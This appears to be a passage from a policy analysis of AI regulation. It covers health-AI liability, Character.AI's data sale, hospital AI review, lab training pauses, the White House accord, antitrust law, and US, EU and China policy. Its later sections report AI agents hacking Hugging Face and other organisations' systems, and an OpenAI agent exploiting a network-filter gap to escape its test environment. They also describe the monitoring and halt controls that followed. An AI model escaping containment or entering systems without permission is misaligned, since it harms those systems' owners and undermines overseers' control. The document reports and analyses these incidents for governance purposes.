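Patients can sue a doctor for malpractice over negligent advice, but people who follow a chatbot's advice do so largely at their own risk, because the companies' terms disclaim responsibility for its accuracy. *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* calls this a "liability gap", since developers benefit from the popularity of their products while users bear almost all the risk of errors. The terms may not protect a company against every lawsuit, but an injured user would have to pay lawyers to challenge them.

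Responsibility is also unclear when clinicians use AI. In October 2026, groups representing healthcare providers asked the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety of medical devices that use generative AI (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). They argued that a tool's makers are best placed to evaluate it. The groups have an interest in limiting their members' liability, but the argument is sound where a hospital cannot inspect the model.

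A company that builds a medical device on another company's AI model may not be able to inspect that model. Covington explains that a start-up building a device on OpenAI's model would have to evaluate the finished product itself, while the FDA's proposal would let OpenAI choose whether to give the agency information about the model. If OpenAI changed the model, the start-up might have to repeat its tests. The start-up could ask for advance notice in its contract, but a small customer has little bargaining power, especially when its supplier sells a competing product.

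Patients in the EU may soon have a stronger legal position against software makers. A directive adopted in 2024 requires EU countries to treat software as a product under their liability laws by 9 December 2026. People injured by software will not have to prove that its maker was negligent, but they will still have to show that it was defective and caused the harm.

### What happened to Character.AI's conversations

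A company's privacy promises may protect users less once it runs out of money. Character.AI, a start-up once valued at more than $1 billion, let people talk with invented characters. It was not a health provider, but children told its chatbots what Maryland's attorney general called their "innermost thoughts and deepest fears" (quoted in Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). The company faced lawsuits claiming that its chatbots had contributed to self-harm, and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

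Character.AI planned to sell its business along with users' conversations, including those of 2.1 million minors. Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, reports that only one bidder was disclosed before the auction, and that this bidder had been formed a day before it was selected. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected, citing the company's promise never to sell users' data.

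In early December a buyer won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million, subject to the court's approval. Character.AI announced that minors' accounts and data would not be part of the transfer. The states' objections may have helped bring this about. Adults' data would still go to the new owner.

US bankruptcy law gives such promises some weight but does not guarantee them. A court can approve a sale that conflicts with a company's privacy policy after appointing an ombudsman to examine the effect on customers and holding a hearing. Creditors want the highest price, and personal data may be among a failed start-up's most valuable assets. The genetic-testing company 23andMe raised similar fears when it went bankrupt in 2025. A nonprofit led by its co-founder then bought it and promised to keep its privacy policies.

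Many health start-ups will probably fail if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic take their customers. They could reduce the risk this poses to users' privacy by deleting conversations after a short time or storing them only on users' devices. But a start-up that did so would lose data it could use to improve its product, and users would find it easier to leave.

### Who checks AI in hospitals

When neither the developer nor a regulator has tested a tool thoroughly, the hospital has to do it. *Making shiny objects illuminating* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes how demand for AI is pushing American health systems to set up their own review committees. These committees decide which tools to allow, how to protect patients' data and how to monitor the results. Voluntary groups such as the Coalition for Health AI publish recommendations but cannot enforce them.

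This work needs clinicians, data scientists, security specialists and lawyers, and much of it costs about the same in a small hospital as in a large one. As an illustration, suppose a review team costs $400,000 a year:

| Hospital system | Patient visits a year | Cost of checking per visit |
|---|---|---|
| Large network | 2,000,000 | $0.20 |
| Small rural hospital | 40,000 | $10.00 |

A small hospital may have to trust an AI supplier's figures or do without the tool. A national survey, reported in *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025), supports this concern. It found that 61% of hospitals using predictive models had checked the models' accuracy on local patients, and 44% had checked them for bias. Hospitals with higher profit margins were more likely to do these checks. The survey mostly concerned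 older kinds of AI, which are easier to test than chatbots because they give a more limited range of answers.

Hospitals could share the work of testing AI tools by publishing their results or paying for a common testing centre. Each hospital would still need to check how a tool performs with its own patients and record system, but it could build on the shared results. Suppliers might resist because those results would make it easier to compare their products with a rival's.

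### Warnings about corporate dominance

In its 2024 guidance on large generative models in health, the World Health Organization (WHO) warned that competition could lead to a race to the bottom, in which companies try to release products first even if they are unsafe or don't work. The WHO also feared that the cost of training such models would leave a few large companies in control of them, with universities and governments unable to keep up. Health services might then depend on companies whose priorities they could not influence.

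The WHO recommended that governments fund public computing power and datasets for developers who agree to follow ethical principles. It also recommended that a government agency assess health models before use, and that independent auditors examine widely used models after release and report results separately for groups such as older or disabled people. The guidance is not binding, and all of these measures would be expensive.

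Poorer countries have the least bargaining power. Van Kessel and colleagues warn that these countries could become testing grounds for tools that companies designed for richer ones, without proper oversight or local benefit. Open-weight models offer a partial alternative, because a hospital can keep using them even if the developer changes its plans.

### The cost of slow approval

Companies reply that caution can also harm patients. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that badly designed rules could delay useful tools, discourage investment and cede American leadership in medical AI to foreign competitors. The Chamber represents businesses that would profit from faster approval, but its point about delay is valid. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, better detection meant that doctors could start treatment earlier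 for 67 more of every 1,000 cancers. But waiting for evidence also has value, since nobody could have been confident of this benefit without the trial.

Whether early release is better depends on how likely a product is to work and how quickly someone would notice if it didn't. Suppose a new tool would prevent 500 serious injuries a year if it works, but cause 1,500 if it doesn't. A regulator can allow it now or require a year of testing first. If nobody would discover a failure until the year was over, early release does more good than harm on average only if the chance that the tool works is above:

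1,500 ÷ (1,500 + 500) = 75%

If close monitoring would reveal a failure within two months, a bad tool would cause only 250 injuries before its withdrawal. The threshold then falls to:

250 ÷ (250 + 500) ≈ 33%

Good monitoring can therefore justify faster approval, an exchange the FDA raised in its August paper. But monitoring requires someone to collect reports of harm and act on them. Medical device makers must report serious injuries to the FDA, while developers whose chatbots fall outside device law do not have to.

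## Agreements and laws meant to slow the race

Health regulators mostly deal with finished products, but the dangers that led AI companies to ask for a slowdown in 2026 arose while developers were training and testing unreleased models. An agreement to slow this work can help if it convinces each company that its rivals will wait too. A law can also penalize companies that don't wait.

### When one company stops

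OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. In August, after its agents hacked Hugging Face, it stopped some reinforcement learning for two weeks and moved resources to safety (Heath, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, 2026). It paused again after an agent escaped its test environment on 20 September. According to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报, the agent was working on a search task when it found a gap in the environment's network filters and used it to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and staff received it three minutes later. The company stopped training and evaluating its newest models, and abandoned the training run in which the escape happened.

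Work resumed on 1 October. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

The pauses delayed OpenAI's research but lost it few immediate sales, because ChatGPT and its other services kept running. It launched Astra 16 days after announcing the August pause and unveiled several new products during the September one. That month, it was so short of computing capacity that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, as Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. If OpenAI could move chips from paused training to paying customers, pausing hurt it less than it would hurt a company with spare capacity.

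Anthropic delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted better protection for the model's weights and better alignment. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, although Anthropic had earlier disclosed four cases of Claude models entering other organisations' systems without permission. He called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

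Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Taking the middle of the range, about 6% of the delay carries through:

2.5 days ÷ 42 days ≈ 6%

The six-week delay can be a real sacrifice for Anthropic in its competition with OpenAI, but it gives the rest of the world very little extra time because Anthropic's staff can keep running smaller experiments and use the results when the large training run begins. Anthropic's stated purpose, however, was to protect one model better, and those protections are useful whenever the model arrives.

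Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. If it continued to do this as AI took over more of the research, the forecasters expect that full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later, and automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. This effect is much larger than that of the six-week delay because the wait applies to every new model, and holding one back also delays the next, which it would have helped to build. This matters more as AI does more of the work. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) cites a METR finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, mostly for this reason.

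Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, Parekh notes, whereas AI stocks had fallen in September after several chief executives called for slower development. Investors may mind a short delay at one company less than a slowdown of the whole industry, though one morning's trading is weak evidence for this.

Anthropic can end both measures whenever it likes, since it dropped its standing commitment to pause in February.

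### Asking everyone to slow down

In June 2026 Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. At the end of July, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any company from slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees had signed within days.

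The letter did not commit its signers' employers to anything. It could still change what companies expect of each other, because executives at each one learned that many of their rivals' researchers also wanted to slow down. Altman endorsed the idea and said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

The warnings became sharper in September. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed "for much longer". Two days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced he was leaving Anthropic and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) quote both men in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. They also quote Anthropic's head of alignment science, who agreed with Coxon about the danger but believed the company was trying its best.

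Altman then told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. That weekend Amodei published an essay proposing evaluators inside every company, joint control of the pace of development by industry and democratic governments, and talks with China alongside continued export controls. Martin writes that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed within a day that development should slow down.

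Nobody named a date, a speed or a penalty, so no company had reason to expect that the others would wait. Altman did change one incentive at OpenAI by delaying its stock-market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". A private company doesn't have to explain missed launches to public shareholders every quarter. But private investors have expectations too, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from them at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

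### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's new name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. As Mascellino (2026) explains in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, they agreed on four layers of control for frontier models:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking other systems.
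- A separate internal team makes sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- A committee of independent board members receives reports from all of these groups.

This arrangement resembles how banks control financial risk. It could make executives more careful, because directors who receive a written warning find it harder to claim ignorance later. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, and an audit committee might have heard those warnings.

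But the accord does little to reduce rivalry. It sets no limit on speed and no penalties, and Trump called it only "morally binding". A company that trains faster than the others keeps the whole advantage. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can decide how far their oversight goes. Two auditors could therefore approve very different standards. No Chinese developer signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon.

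Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei described the accord to reporters as only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as a finished success. The signatories accepted that governments might one day turn the measures into law. They also promised to meet regularly to set safety standards, though meetings between competitors can create legal problems.

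### What antitrust law allows

The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, and weigh the benefits and harms of most others. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic privately agreed to hold back better models for six months, a court could see this as limiting what customers can buy.

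AI companies that privately agreed to pause development might not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered an engineering association's rule that stopped its members from competing on price. The engineers argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The court replied that competitors could not defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself was harmful, and that they should take this argument to Congress. AI companies that justified a pause by saying that racing is dangerous would be making much the same claim.

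| What the companies do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| One company decides alone to delay its model | Very low |
| Several companies ask Congress for a speed limit | Low, because the law protects joint lobbying |
| They share details of an attack or a dangerous fault | Low, if they leave out prices and launch plans |
| They develop a common safety test | Usually low, if rivals can use it and each company sets its own schedule |
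| They agree on launch dates or a maximum speed | High |

Chatbot subscribers tested these limits on 18 September, when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. The Associated Press (2026) reported their claim that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. The subscribers will have to show more than similar opinions, because courts don't usually infer a conspiracy just because competitors act alike. Each chief executive could have reached the same view independently after the summer's incidents. A public offer to slow down if others do would be legally riskier for a company, because it can look like an invitation to agree.

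Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. Most antitrust experts who answered a question from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. An exemption could also give companies cover to discuss prices or customers. Guidance would reassure cautious lawyers, but it would not stop private lawsuits like the subscribers'.

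Companies can avoid most of this difficulty if the government sets the pace of development. A developer that obeys a public rule has not made a deal with its competitors, even if it lobbied for the rule.

### American laws and bills

California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, covers developers that use more than 10^26 calculations to train a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also summarize for the state the risks from models they use internally. All covered developers must report serious incidents, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline.

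These laws make it riskier to break a published promise, but a company can still weaken the promise. In California it must publish the new framework and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation. At its third-quarter rate of revenue, Anthropic takes in that much in about eight minutes:

$16.96 billion ÷ 92 days ≈ $184 million a day, or $128,000 a minute

The fine alone would hardly change a launch date, but bad publicity or a lawsuit citing the violation might cost a company far more. Neither state can order a company to slow its research.

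At the federal level, Trump signed an order in June that gives the government a chance to review powerful models before their release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* reports that a draft allowed 90 days for the review and the final version allows 30. Trump had put off signing the stricter draft after objections from the industry and Sacks. A review before release delays sales of a model but not the company's internal use of it.

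Members of Congress have proposed going further, but none of the bills in the table had become law by early December 2026. Transformer compared the first three bills that month and found that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and would leave stronger state laws in place.

| Proposal | How officials would check compliance | Effect on the race |
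|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Evaluations of models | Could block a dangerous model, but sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before each release of an advanced model | Every developer would have to wait for approval |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Could limit how fast capabilities grow; most measures would start after 18 months |
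| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar) | A new Department of Artificial Intelligence | Would outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced development |

The SAFE AI Act would affect the widest range of incentives. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. But most of its provisions would take effect 18 months after passage, which is as long as the whole final stretch of the race in Gan's scenario. Even if Congress passed the law in January 2027, those provisions would not apply until the summer of 2028.

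Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January, which improves the prospects for such bills, though Trump could still veto them. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president has said the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them.

### How a law could limit speed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and wider pacing of the frontier. He considers a general pause neither feasible nor desirable.

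The speed limit would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of later ones, and a regulator could lengthen the wait. Amodei chose this design because AI already helps with AI research in many harmless ways, such as writing code to filter data, and a complete ban would be hard to define. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect that a rule starting in January 2027 would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months, though both estimates are very uncertain.

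Anthropic's own 14-day wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long as the one it wants for everyone. The difference fits the company's argument that it can be more cautious when its rivals must be equally cautious.

Inspectors would need to see which models a company's engineers use, and for what. This is one reason to combine the waiting period with evaluators who have access similar to an employee's. The words "much more capable" could also create a loophole, because a company might improve its model in many small steps, none large enough to trigger the wait. The forecasters assumed that the wait would apply to every small improvement, so a narrower rule would achieve less.

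Lifland supports the waiting period but would like a longer one. He also favours capping the compute that companies use for AI research. He thinks a cap would work better for now than blocking dangerous models until their developers improve safety, because experts will disagree about whether a model is safe enough. OpenAI prefers to require evidence about safety before training continues, but admits that such evidence cannot yet be as rigorous for AI as it is in aviation or nuclear power.

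A cap on chips would require regulators to count chips, which is easier than judging a model's intentions. But if the cap exempted safety research, a company could label capability research as safety work, and without an exemption the cap would slow safety researchers too. Regulators would also have to adjust the cap as researchers found ways to do more with the same chips.

### Europe's powers

The European Union has binding rules for general-purpose models. Developers must document their models, and those whose models pose "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk when training takes more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of California's threshold. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine developers.

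The maximum fine is 3% of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, using the leaked figure for 2025, that comes to:

3% × $13.07 billion ≈ $392 million

This penalty is almost 400 times California's maximum for a single violation, and it increases with the company's size. Losing access to European customers could cost even more. A developer that skipped required tests to launch sooner would therefore risk some of the revenue it hoped to gain.

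The Commission has yet to show how it will use these powers. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked them how they contain and test their models.

The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the escapes. If they are right, Europe's strongest powers apply only after some of the most dangerous work is over. California's requirements for incident reports and internal risk summaries would cover that earlier stage better, though with much smaller penalties.

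### If a foreign rival keeps going

Any company that sells in Europe must follow the European rules, wherever it is based. A Chinese developer that offers its model in Europe has the same duties as OpenAI. But Europe can't stop that developer from training a stronger model for use in China, or prevent people from downloading weights that are already online. American laws can similarly restrict what a foreign company sells in the United States, but have little control over what it trains at home.

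In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the simplest objection to any national slowdown: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If the 60-to-90-day wait delayed the most advanced systems by three and a half to five months and did not affect China, it would use up between 29% of a 12-month lead and 83% of a 6-month lead. A lead of only about three months would disappear.

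That calculation is too pessimistic if the companies that are behind depend on those ahead. Chinese companies that train partly on American models' answers would have less to learn from while the Americans waited. The export controls that Amodei supports could also preserve some of the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts this reasoning and agrees that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

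Lifland thinks the lead is far too short. He expects that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence will take many years of slower development, which no American law can provide unless China slows down too. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if that failed and China was determined to race, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing. Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. A domestic law could provide a few extra months, but ten years would require an agreement that includes China.

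An agreement between the United States and China to limit AI training would need a way to check data centres in both countries, because each government would fear that the other was training models in secret. Little of this exists yet. The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which could prevent misunderstandings but would not limit training in either country. Trump's position is unclear. He spoke of "joint guardrails" after meeting Xi, but Kornbluh quotes him as saying in China that the United States opposes "anything to control" the technology.

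### Do the leaders want protection from cheaper rivals?

Sacks called Amodei's November proposals "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the industry instead of the public. The suspicion is reasonable. Frontier developers lose revenue when cheap open-weight models catch up, and a law that makes it harder to publish such models would protect their prices. Rules can also have fixed costs that large companies barely notice. Suppose evaluations and audits cost each developer $50 million a year:

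| Developer | Annual revenue | Share of revenue spent on compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, at its third-quarter rate | $68 billion | 0.07% |
| A start-up | $500 million | 10% |

Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting smaller companies, as California does from its strictest duties. An exemption based on revenue could also cover a small company with a very dangerous model, so a threshold based on the model's capabilities would be safer, though capabilities are harder to measure.

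A licence that every developer must buy is hardest on newcomers, but a waiting period for the most capable new models would mainly hold back the leaders and let others catch up. A leader that only wanted protection from competition would have little reason to request one. Amodei also opposes using a federal law to override most stronger state laws, and doesn't want companies to escape liability by showing that they followed the rules. Both positions could cost Anthropic money, but the tighter chip controls he supports would hurt some of its cheapest competitors.

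Other critics suspect that the companies don't want any rules. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, complained that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. The history of Trump's June order gives this some support, since industry pressure shortened the review.

A company can sincerely fear its own technology and still prefer rules that suit its business. It may even need a common rule to act on its fear, as Bueno de Mesquita argues. Lawmakers can therefore judge a rule without settling whether Amodei and Altman are sincere. They can ask whether it would still reduce the danger if another company led the race, and whether a new competitor with a safe model could afford to comply. Companies' lobbying on the details of the 2027 bills will be better evidence of what they want than their public appeals.
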